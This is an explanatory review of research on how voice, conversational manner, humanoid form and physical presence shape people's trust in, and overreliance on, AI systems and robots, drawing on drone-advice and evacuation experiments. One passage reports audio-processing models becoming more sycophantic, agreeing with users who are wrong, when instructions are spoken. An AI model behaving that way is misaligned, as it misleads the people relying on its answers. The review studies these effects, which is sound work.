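Cohn and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, a form of stated trust close to a judgement of competence. They did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

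A machine can talk without having a human form. For instance, researchers have used such a machine in simulated drone-strike decisions.

### How a voice could make an answer seem accurate

Several qualities of a voice could lead people to overestimate the accuracy of what they hear. Neither Waytz and colleagues nor Cohn and colleagues isolated these qualities, so the explanations below are predictions based on how people listen to each other.

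Fluent speech is easy to follow, and listeners may mistake that ease for a sign that the content is true. People who are unsure often pause, restart a sentence or say "um" while they search for an answer. A synthetic voice can read out a made-up answer without any of these signs of doubt. Listeners also can't go back to check whether one sentence contradicts another, as readers can.

A low pitch may suggest age or authority. A falling pitch at the end of "This ticket is valid" also makes it sound like a statement, while a rising pitch makes it sound like a question. A system that ends every sentence on a falling pitch will therefore make its guesses sound certain.

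The pace of speech could raise or lower trust, depending on the listener and the subject. A fairly quick pace can suggest that the speaker knows the answer without having to work it out, and it leaves the listener less time to think of objections. At a very slow pace, the same words may sound hesitant, although some listeners could take them as careful.

Expressed confidence misleads people when they judge a machine by a rule that works for humans but not for that machine. Suppose a ticket clerk gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and sounds sure in 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Of the 80 answers that sound sure, 72 are right, so a passenger who hears one can reasonably be 90% confident that it is right.

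When the clerk hesitates, 8 answers are right and 12 are wrong. The passenger has good reason to check those.

Suppose a synthetic voice reads out the ticket model's answers, which are also right 80 times in 100, and sounds sure every time. A passenger can't tell from the voice which answers are right. If they are used to human clerks, they will expect one confident answer in ten to be wrong, but one in five will be. They also won't hear any hesitation that would prompt them to check.

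The passenger in this example makes the mistake by relying on experience that works well with people. Text can also sound overconfident, so a comparison of speech and text has to use the same wording in both to show what the voice adds.

### When the spoken answer is less accurate

Voice experiments usually keep the answers constant, but real products may give different answers by voice than in text. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) compares AI systems' accuracy on the same questions in text and by voice. Across 2,931 questions, the model GPT-5 was 24.7 percentage points more accurate in text than a voice system that used GPT-5 for its reasoning. The gap between the text and voice versions of Google's Gemini was 39.7 points.

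The questions tested reasoning, so the gap could be smaller for simple requests. In some comparisons, the text system also had more time to work on its answer. The systems were from 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

The result still matters for calibrating trust. If a ticket model that is right 80% of the time in writing lost 24.7 percentage points when it spoke, it would be right only about 55% of the time, and passengers should trust the spoken version considerably less. If they thought the spoken answers were more accurate, as Cohn's participants did, they would trust the less accurate version more.

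Speaking to a system can also change its answers. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested models that process audio for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The models were more sycophantic when instructions were given in synthetic speech than when the same instructions were typed.

A passenger who says aloud, "Surely this ticket works on the 5.40 train," may therefore be more likely to get a mistaken yes than one who types the same words, and would hear it in a confident voice. This experiment measured the models' behaviour and did not test whether people would believe them.

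Speech could also help people judge how much to trust a system. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) predicts that spoken explanations improve trust calibration but convey information less efficiently than text and preserve less factual detail. It predicts that spoken explanations that use analogies strike the best balance. But these predictions come from simulating a theoretical model, with no human listeners. They are worth testing in an experiment, but are much weaker evidence than Cohn and colleagues' results from more than 2,000 people.

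### Conversational manner

A machine's wording can also make it seem human. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, list small talk, emotional expressions and pronouns among the language cues that designers use, along with behaviour such as emoticons and turn-taking gestures. The 30 American technology workers in their focus groups had competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant. They raised a wide range of possible risks but had little guidance for dealing with them. Their opinions are informed but do not show how users respond.

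Some experiments have found that a human-like manner does little to increase trust. In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated chatbot conversations on likability, human likeness, affective trust (based on feelings towards the chatbot) and cognitive trust (based on its apparent ability). Companion-like behaviour as a whole had no significant effect on ratings of human likeness or affective trust, and both estimates were slightly negative.

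Participants had less cognitive trust in a chatbot that claimed a human quality, either by saying it had a relationship with the user or by describing itself as reasoning. They also had less cognitive trust in one that pointed out it was an AI.

How often participants used AI strongly predicted their ratings, with a coefficient of 0.51 for cognitive trust. The overall effect of companion-like behaviour was −0.07 on human likeness and −0.06 on affective trust. These figures come from different statistical models and outcomes, so their sizes are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some people bring a general trust in AI to the conversation, however the AI behaves. The study measured liking and stated trust, not how often participants accepted wrong answers.

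*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Sixty people used eight sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality, including its decency, vibrancy and subservience, while discussing stress at work, a strange dream and a difficult team project with it. They said that the chatbot seemed more human-like and that they trusted it more.

But they could also choose how it behaved, and people may trust a system more because they control it. The conversations were mostly about support, where there is often no single right answer. So the result concerns stated trust, and is only weak evidence about whether a more human-like personality would lead people to accept a false statement.

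*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) does measure this, in an experiment where chatbots gave both right and wrong advice to ASHAs, community health workers in India. One chatbot presented itself as a friend, another spoke for the health department, and a third was neutral, for comparison. The table shows the results for cases with a fairly clear answer.

| Chatbot | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
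|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 75% | 90% | −15 points |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | +81.4 points |

The workers accepted significantly more wrong advice from the friend than from the neutral chatbot, and significantly less from the health department. They accepted the friend's wrong advice more often than its right advice, but the friend's overall effect on calibration was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that they accepted both at similar rates than that they preferred the wrong advice.

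The workers rejected almost all of the health department's wrong advice, although simple deference to authority should have made them accept more of it. Perhaps the official framing led them to check the advice against their training, while the friendly framing made checking feel unnecessary, but the experiment does not show whether this is the reason.

These percentages are also imprecise. Across the experiment, the odds that workers would trust right advice were 3.9 times the odds for wrong advice, but the plausible range ran from 1.68 to 9.06. The chatbots also differed in the social role they claimed, so the result does not reflect warmth or human likeness alone. Still, it shows that a change of framing can go with a large difference in how many errors people catch, even when no face is involved.

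*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studies chatbot warmth and users' characteristics in information searches. Participants who trusted the chatbot more gave more accurate answers when it was right and less accurate answers when it was wrong. Those more familiar with chatbots were also less accurate when it was wrong, so regular use does not necessarily teach people to spot mistakes. These associations between users' characteristics and their answers do not show that warmth caused the errors.

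Plain text can have a similar effect if it seems to give good reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers varied whether a model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

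An experiment that compares a chatbot with a talking avatar should therefore keep the explanations and sources the same in both. If only the chatbot provides links, people may accept more wrong answers from the avatar because they have one less way to check them. Researchers would then mistakenly attribute the effect of the missing links to the face and voice.

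## Humanoid bodies and physical presence

When a company turns its on-screen talking avatar into a humanoid robot, the machine gains both a physical presence in the room with the passenger and a human-shaped body. These features can also occur separately, as in a ticket machine on wheels, which is present but doesn't look human, or a video of a humanoid robot, which has only the human shape.

To separate the two, the railway company would need four versions of its robot, all giving the same answers.

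| | In the station hall | On a screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Human shape** | Humanoid robot | Video of the humanoid |
| **No human shape** | Box on wheels | Video of the box |

Comparing the hall with the screen shows the effect of presence, and comparing the humanoid with the box shows the effect of shape.

Robots also differ in how closely they resemble people. *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) distinguishes humanoids from androids. A humanoid has a head, a torso and sometimes legs, but people can easily see that it is a machine. An android imitates human appearance as closely as possible, with features such as silicone skin, a wig and clothes.

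### Being in the room

In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), a humanoid robot asked people to move books. Some participants were in the room with the robot, and others saw it over live video. Both groups readily greeted it and cooperated with its ordinary requests. But when the robot made the odd request to throw books into the trash, people complied more often if they were in the room with it (Deng et al., 2019, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*). Participants in the room also gave the robot more personal space.

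To check whether people watching the video had simply misread the robot's gestures, Bainbridge and colleagues added three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures clearer, but the difference remained.

The robot had the same human shape in both groups, so its physical presence caused the difference in how people responded to the request they had most reason to question. It is less certain that they responded differently because they trusted the robot more. They may have assumed that it knew something about the books that they did not, which would be trust in its competence, or they may have found it harder to refuse a machine standing in front of them.

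Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 experiments that compared a physical robot with a virtual or less fully embodied agent. Results were wholly positive for the physical robot in 63.1% of the experiments, mostly or wholly negative in 6.1%, and neutral or mostly positive in the rest. Among the experiments with a clear result for task performance, 37 favoured the physical robot, 12 showed no difference and 3 favoured the alternative.

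These counts are weak evidence about trust. They cover many other outcomes, such as enjoyment and learning, and they record the direction of each result but not its size. In addition, 24 of the 65 experiments had fewer than 30 participants.

The review also treats compliance as a kind of task performance, so Bainbridge's result counts in favour of the physical robot, though it also suggests a risk of overreliance. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, but this too helps people only when the robot's advice is good.

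*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, combined the results of experiments that compared a robot in the room with the same type of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how human-like the robot seemed, how engaged people were, or how strongly they experienced it as a real social partner.

This does not show that the two forms are equivalent. The estimated correlation between the robot's form and the sense of a social partner was −0.12, with a plausible range of −0.41 to 0.16, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one. Results also varied widely between experiments, so presence may matter for some tasks and not for others. Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse trust itself.

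Experiments that measured trust have had mixed results. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites one that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. In healthcare, however, people trusted physical robots more than tablets and were more likely to follow the robots' instructions. Robots and tablets also differ in shape, so physical presence may not fully explain this result.

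### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, who also ran the virtual-reality evacuation experiments, have tested a robot's physical presence and its shape separately, and recorded what people did with its advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants controlled a simulated armed drone.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence, then did both again after hearing the robot's opinion. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile.

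The robot agreed with the participant in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whatever the right answer was, so its opinion was no guide to whether the participant was right. Participants did not know this, but the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. They never learned whether their answers were right.

The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. They also explained that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing.

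The first experiment tested the effect of physical presence on 135 university students. About half sat two metres from a 1.75-metre-tall humanoid robot with moving arms and a face projected from inside its head. The others saw a projection of the same robot at the same height. Both versions spoke, gestured and reacted to participants' choices in the same way.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and went against their original identification in 61.9% of decisions about whether to fire. When the robot agreed, they changed their identification only 1.2% of the time, so they were not simply having second thoughts.

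Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The robot disagreed at random and there were only two possible answers, so it was wrong in about 72% of disagreements. Participants who ignored it would have stayed at about 72% accuracy, while those who always gave in would have dropped to about 28%. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much.

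Participants were somewhat selective about when they reversed their answers. They were more likely to reverse an answer that was wrong than one that was right, and those who reversed had been less confident beforehand (49 out of 100) than those who did not (66). Participants were also more reluctant to reverse their answer when they had first identified the target as civilian.

The robot affected people's confidence even when it didn't change their answers. Its agreement raised their confidence by an average of 16 points, although it agreed at random. People who kept their answers when it disagreed became about 9 points less confident.

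None of these effects differed detectably between the physical robot and the projection. Participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.86), but their decisions did not show that they relied on it more. The estimate of this difference in reliance has a wide margin of error, so a moderate effect of physical presence remains possible.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the robot's human-like appearance and manner were so prominent in both versions that they masked any effect of presence. Their result may also differ from Bainbridge's because of the type of request. A robot's physical presence may make it harder to refuse without making its advice more believable. People asked to throw away books could see that the request was strange and had to decide whether to refuse, while the drone operators could not tell whether the robot was wrong.

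### Human shape and interactive speech

The second experiment tested the effect of body shape, using the same task online with 423 American adults. One group worked with an animated version of the humanoid. Another worked with a motionless machine fitted with cameras, which had the same voice and responded to participants' choices in the same words. A third group worked with the same machine, but it explained the task aloud and then gave its opinions only in a text box.

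| Version | Answers reversed when it disagreed | Rated human likeness (out of 5) | Rated intelligence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talks | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Machine that talks | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Mostly silent machine | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

In this comparison, a human shape did not measurably increase reliance. The humanoid and the talking machine said the same things in the same voice, and people gave in to the humanoid slightly less often. They also rated the two about equally human-like, although only the humanoid had a face and arms.

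Talking and reacting made more difference, raising the reversal rate for the same machine from 65.1% to 68.9%. Both talking versions changed people's identifications more often than the mostly silent one, and the differences were statistically significant. The effect on decisions to fire was borderline for the humanoid and not significant for the talking machine.

The increase is small compared with how often people gave in to every version. In 1,000 disagreements, people would reverse themselves about 651 times with the mostly silent machine and 679 times with the humanoid, so removing the humanoid's body, voice and reactions would prevent only about 28 reversals. Holbrook and colleagues point out that even a small increase matters when lives are at stake and many people use a system.

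So most of the overreliance came from something other than the human-like features that the researchers varied. One likely cause is that people doubted their own ability. On a five-point scale, they rated their own ability at the task 2.85 and the machines' 3.78. Those who thought the machine was better were more likely to defer to it.

In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press statement about the experiments, Holbrook suggests another cause. People see AI do extraordinary things in one area and assume it will be just as good in others. That assumption would raise trust in a plain box as much as in a humanoid.

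Participants had one clue that something was wrong, which was how often they disagreed with the robot. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should disagree in about 32 rounds out of 100. If they disagree in half of the rounds, at least one of them is probably guessing. Twelve rounds are too few to be sure of this, and people who already doubted their memory could easily have concluded that they were the ones guessing.

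The mostly silent machine had explained the task in a human-sounding voice, so its 65.1% is not a pure measure of trust in machines without human-like features. A computer that used only text might have changed fewer minds. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, and people who are unsure may give in just as often to a person who disagrees with them.

The humanoid had a less expected effect on confidence. People who held firm against it became 10.6 points less confident, compared with 7.1 points for the mostly silent machine. But people who gave in to the humanoid gained only 2.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the machine. If they had found the humanoid's advice more convincing, they should have gained at least as much confidence as people who gave in to the machine. Some may instead have given in because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with something that had a face and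 expressed its disapproval.

Perceived competence still seems to have mattered, since people in both experiments who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people gave in at least partly because they trusted the robot's ability, not only out of deference or a wish to conform. But participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it as intelligent to justify having followed it.

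### Whether the body suits the job

Holbrook and colleagues propose that shape mattered so little because trust depends on how well a machine's form seems to fit its task. Recognising symbols on photographs requires no social skill, and a machine with cameras looks well suited to it. A humanoid might have a larger advantage in negotiating or judging someone's intentions, because its face and gestures make it seem to understand people.

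This explanation is a more specific version of the idea that people infer abilities from form. If it is right, passengers at the station would trust a box with a scanner as much as a humanoid to check a ticket, but would prefer the humanoid to settle a dispute over a seat. Holbrook and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing their results and used only one kind of task, so they have not tested it.

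A 2025 study suggests that shape can matter more for home robots. The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?* describes the study, by researchers at the University of California, Merced, and Pennsylvania State University, where the drone experiments also originated. Participants considered three humanoids (one male, one female and one gender-neutral) and one non-humanoid with mechanical appendages. They reported how far they would trust each one to look after valuables, personal information, pets, children and elderly people.

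Participants trusted the non-humanoid robot less than the humanoids for every task, and the humanoids' gender made no difference. They also saw the non-humanoid robot as less intelligent, less likeable and less alive. Trusting a robot with belongings and information was linked to how intelligent it seemed, while trusting it with children and elderly people was linked more closely to how likeable and alive it seemed.

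Hands may make a robot better at picking up a toddler, but participants trusted the non-humanoid robot less even to keep information safe, which doesn't require hands. The researchers conclude that the robot's shape lowered trust by making it seem less human, and therefore less intelligent and likeable.

That result is hard to explain by fit alone, unless people think of keeping a secret as a social skill. It also contrasts with the drone experiment, where people rated the talking machine as at least as intelligent as the humanoid. The home study tested only one non-humanoid design, so people may have disliked that particular robot, and a friendlier-looking box might have done better.

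Participants in the home study imagined trusting a robot, while the drone experiments recorded whether participants followed a robot's advice. The home study is evidence that a human shape can raise stated trust. The drone experiments are stronger evidence about reliance, although they involved a very different task.

Deng and colleagues argue that a robot's body matters most at the start. As people watch the robot work, they rely less on its appearance and more on how well it performs. The drone operators could not judge the robot's performance because they never found out which of its answers were wrong.

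### The uncanny valley

A more human-like appearance can also make people uncomfortable. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost but not quite human. At that point, he suggested, people find them eerie and like them much less. Liking recovers, in his account, once a robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. Researchers call this idea the uncanny valley because the drop in liking looks like a valley on a graph.

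Mori based the graph on his own experience and conjecture. Psychologists have since proposed many explanations, including that near-human figures remind people of illness or death. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes one with strong experimental support: people are disturbed by mismatched features, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human-looking face.

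If the uncanny valley affects trust, passengers should trust an obviously mechanical humanoid more than an android with realistic skin and slightly unnatural eyes, even when both give the same answers. Making a robot more human-like could then lower trust in its competence.

Mara and colleagues tested for the uncanny valley by combining 49 studies with 3,556 participants. The studies included 131 evaluations of robots on the Godspeed scales for human likeness and likeability. Liking rose as robots became more human-like, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the human-likeness scale. The researchers found no drop after that.

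This doesn't refute Mori, because almost none of the robots were human-like enough to test his idea. The highest average rating for human likeness was 4.14 out of 5, and ratings above 3.5 were rare. A third of the evaluations were of one humanoid model, NAO. To test for the uncanny valley, researchers would need many more studies of realistic androids.

People liked more human-like robots slightly more, but human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking. Robots that communicated were more likeable than mute ones, but not significantly more human-like. Moving robots seemed more human-like than static ones, but were not more likeable. Making a robot seem more human therefore does not necessarily make people like it more, and none of these ratings measured trust.

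Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that considered trust or something close to it, such as perceived competence or willingness to take advice. Of these, 41 tested whether the uncanny valley affected trust. Seventeen found a direct effect and 24 found an effect that depended on or worked through other factors, with some studies finding both. Ten found no effect. Another seven studies did not produce the uncanny valley at all.

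The reviewers relied on each study's interpretation of its results, so these counts do not mean that all the effects were well established. In an experiment by Mathur and Reichling (2016), people looked at pictures of robot faces and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to robots with almost-human faces, and the amounts followed much the same curve as their liking for the faces.

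An investment game mainly tests trust in a partner's fairness. Jung and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing trust in competence. They showed 505 people pictures of increasingly human-like robots, presented as either tutors or hotel receptionists. Trust dipped in both roles, but less for the tutors. People may be more willing to overlook an unsettling appearance when they think a robot has expertise.

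The uncanny valley also seems to depend on the viewer's age. Tu and colleagues (2020) found that younger and middle-aged adults trusted almost-human faces less, whereas the more human-like a robot looked, the more people over 60 trusted it. People can also find a figure eerie without trusting it less. Kim (2022) found that hyper-realistic avatars seemed more uncanny than cartoonish ones, but equally trustworthy.

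The measures in this research are weak. None of the 53 studies measured trust through people's behaviour while they interacted with a machine. In 46 of them, researchers relied entirely on what people said about their trust or intentions. The other seven observed people's decisions, but in five of those the participants responded to pictures or hypothetical situations, and the two that involved a live interaction assessed competence rather than trust.

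How much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Alipour and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people said they trusted a more human-like agent more, but the quality of its advice, not its appearance, affected how far they relied on it. An eerie android might likewise make passengers uncomfortable without changing whether they follow its advice. If it did make them more cautious, they might reject more of its wrong answers, more of its right ones, or both.

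## Following robots in emergencies

In an evacuation experiment, a robot points the way out and researchers record whether people go that way. This measures reliance directly, which studies of robots' appearance rarely do. It also tests whether people follow the robot when its advice conflicts with what they can see, such as an exit sign or a crowd running the other way.

In two of these experiments, most people followed a robot that had already got lost in front of them. The robot in one experiment had wheels and pointing arms and looked little like a person. The other experiment compared a humanoid with a less human-like robot, so it gives some idea of how much a human shape adds to trust.

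### A robot guide in a smoke-filled corridor

Robinette, Li and colleagues ran the earlier experiment at Georgia Tech in Atlanta and describe it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Most participants were college students. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), participants expected to read an article and take a test on it. The researchers said they were also testing whether a robot could guide people to a room.

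GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a statement from the university's research institute, describes how each participant followed a brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took 13 people straight to a meeting room. It led another 13 into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

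The participants then read and filled in a survey with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Nobody had told the participants to expect an emergency.

When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights and was pointing with its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They already knew another way out, because they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

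All 26 people followed the robot. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that most of them said afterwards they had noticed its earlier mistake.

However, thirteen people is a small group. Even if a quarter of people would refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost, everyone would follow it in about one in 42 groups of that size. The result is good evidence that most people in this situation would follow the robot, but not that everyone would.

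Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the corridor people had arrived through, so someone who did not know the building might sensibly have gone the other way. Wagner notes in his slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, so the robot probably changed the route that many people took. The main experiment cannot show how many, because it had no group without a robot.

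### Robots that had broken down or pointed to a dark room

The researchers tested another 16 people with robots that failed more obviously. Some watched the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. Wagner lists two groups of this kind, "broken robot" and "immobilized robot". The second had five members, and so did the first, judging by the total of 42 volunteers.

During the emergency itself, the robot pointed the remaining six people to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture. Most of them did not leave the way they had come in.

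Across the project, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail either followed it or stood beside it during the emergency. That includes all 13 in the main experiment, so 14 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have done the same. The researchers wrote that only errors during the emergency persuaded anyone not to follow, so the two exceptions were probably both in the dark-room group. That would mean four of the six people in that group followed the robot or stood beside it.

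The dark-room result is the clearest sign of overreliance, because people could see that the advice was bad. However, the combined figure includes both people who headed for the dark room and people who stood still beside the robot. Standing still would be dangerous in a real fire, but it may show confusion more than trust.

### A robot that did not look human

The robot was a wheeled base with lit arms, so people were willing to follow a machine without a human-like body. The researchers had chosen the arms because they made directions easy to understand. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes how the researchers compared six designs with different combinations of fixed signs, changing displays and arms. People found a robot with a display and several arms the clearest.

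The robot's arms imitate the way a traffic officer points, but it otherwise has very little human likeness. Everyone in the main experiment still followed it, so the experiment cannot show whether a humanoid would have had more influence.

### A humanoid guide in virtual reality

Researchers later moved these experiments into virtual reality because physical emergencies are hard to stage convincingly and the earlier work had left many possible influences untested (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*).

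In December 2026, news outlets reported on a study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, led by the University of California, Merced, that used this approach with about 300 students. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

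Holbrook and colleagues described the procedure in an earlier design paper. Participants first meet a physical robot, which explains the task. They then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the laboratory, with a virtual version of the robot in the same place. They sit in a swivel chair and slide their feet to walk through the simulation. The robot tells them that they will tour some new campus buildings and give their opinions.

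In the first building, the robot encourages participants to explore for two minutes while it follows them. It then asks them to lead the way out through any exit they like. This is meant to show them that they can leave the robot and that every exit works.

In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Participants then hear gunshots and screams and see other characters running away. A gunman kills one character in front of them, and a nearby window shatters. Participants can hide behind a large whiteboard, and several characters escape through nearby exits. The robot first recommends hiding instead of using those exits, and later tries to lead participants to a distant exit near the gunman.

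The completed study also simulated a fire. A device around the participant's neck gave off a smell of smoke, and a heater blew warm air, according to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026). The copy of the laboratory even included the red stapler on the desk.

Overall, 59% of the people the robot tried to guide went past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. The table shows how this percentage varied by robot.

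| What happened when the emergency began | Participants who went towards the danger |
|---|---|
| The robot shut down | 0% |
| A non-humanoid robot offered to lead | 49% |
| A humanoid robot offered to lead | 69% |

### How much the human shape added

The humanoid led 20 more people in every 100 towards the danger than the non-humanoid robot did. Researchers often express such a difference as an odds ratio. For the humanoid, 69 people followed for every 31 who did not, so the odds were about 2.2 to 1. For the non-humanoid robot, the odds were 49 to 51, or slightly below 1 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.3.

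About 1.4 times as many people followed the humanoid, not 2.3 times as many, because 69 is about 1.4 times 49.

The precision of these figures depends on how many people met each robot, but 홍 gives only percentages. If each of the three groups had about 100 people, the plausible range would be about 7 to 33 points for the difference and 1.3 to 4.1 for the odds ratio. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the effect of the human shape could be small or large.

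Most of the overreliance did not depend on the robot's human shape. When the robot shut down, everyone went to a safe place or hid, so people went towards the danger because of the robots' guidance. The non-humanoid robot misled 49 people in 100, and the humanoid misled 69. Replacing the humanoid with the non-humanoid robot would prevent about 29% of the cases in which people followed it into danger.

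As in the drone experiments, the less human-like robot still had some human-like features. In the design paper, it also speaks, gives a tour and asks people to follow it. The comparison therefore tests the effect of a human-like body, not of human likeness as a whole. A row of flashing arrows might have misled fewer people.

The two robots may also have differed in other ways. If the humanoid was taller, for instance, people could have seen it more easily through smoke and past running figures. An experiment with several robots of each kind, matched for height and speed, would give a better estimate of the effect of human shape.

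In the drone experiments, by contrast, a human shape made no measurable difference. People may see a human-like body as better suited to guiding someone through a building.

Fear may also increase the effect. The researchers suggest that extreme stress strengthens people's urge to depend on others, which puts them at risk when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. If so, a humanoid's advantage should be smaller on an ordinary tour where its directions are equally bad.

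People who liked the robot were more likely to follow it into danger, which fits both this explanation and a halo effect. Participants rated the robot's likability before the emergency began, so they could not have raised their ratings to justify following it. But this is a correlation, and people who like robots may also be more willing to do what researchers' robots suggest.

### Experiments in which people did not follow

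People have been much more cautious in some online simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of two virtual mazes, with or without a robot. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. A bad one either took about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit.

After a bad first round, the share of people who said they trusted the robot was 53% lower than after a good one. People's stated trust was strongly correlated (0.745) with whether they chose to use the robot again. In the version that told people they had to escape to survive, one failure halved the number who decided to follow the robot.

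This is almost the opposite of what happened in the smoky corridor. In the simulation, people were asked before each maze whether they wanted the robot's help, so it was clear that they could refuse. Nobody asked in the corridor, and some participants may not have realised they had a choice.

Even in the simulations, people were sometimes slow to notice a failure. In early trials, the researchers tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

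In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner tested what happens when a robot and a crowd go in opposite directions. They recruited 480 Americans online and showed them a simulated office. A two-armed robot guided each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by an obviously roundabout route. An alert then appeared, and participants had 40 seconds to escape.

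In half of the versions, one robot led the participant towards an exit on the right. In the others, robots stood at junctions and pointed the way from one to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The table shows how many people followed the robots' directions. Each figure is based on about 60 people.

| Situation | One robot leads the way | Robots stand and point |
|---|---|---|
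| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd goes the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd goes the other way | 12% | 3% |

How the robot gave directions made a large difference. With no crowd and no earlier mistake, the share of people who followed was 48 percentage points higher for a robot that led the way than for robots that stood and pointed. This is more than twice the gap between the humanoid and the non-humanoid robot in virtual reality, although the experiments are too different for an exact comparison.

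A robot's earlier mistake made people less likely to follow it, especially when they could see an alternative. When the robot led the way, the mistake reduced following by 15 points without a crowd and by 33 points with one. People may keep following a robot they distrust because they have no better idea where to go. Some participants in the maze experiments said they followed the robot because an unreliable guide was better than none.

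People who don't follow a robot are not always showing good judgement. In Nayyar and Wagner's office, both exits were the same distance away and neither was visible at first, so the crowd might have been wrong. A crowd can also block a door if everyone heads for it. Wagner cites the 2003 Station nightclub fire in the United States, in which about 100 people died, as an example. A robot that persuaded some of the crowd to use another exit could save lives.

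Physical robots do not always attract many followers either. Wagner cites a 2015 experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12% of people followed a robot guide in a simulated evacuation. The Georgia Tech figure of 100% therefore does not describe how people respond to evacuation robots in general.

The Georgia Tech participants were alone with the robot, had few other cues and had just followed it to a room. The virtual-reality participants had other people to copy, at least in Holbrook and colleagues' shooting scenario, but had already spent several minutes with a robot that talked to them. No single experiment has yet varied all these conditions, so it is unclear which matters most.

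### Stress

People may follow a robot in an emergency because they stop considering other options. Wagner, Robinette and Howard cite research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions. They suggest adrenaline might narrow attention to the most obvious route, which in the corridor was the one the robot pointed to. Few participants noticed the exit sign, and many focused almost entirely on the robot.

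If people did not know they had a choice, following the robot was not a decision to trust it. 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that people inferred this afterwards from their own behavior. A person who follows a robot without thinking can honestly report trust that did not affect what they did.

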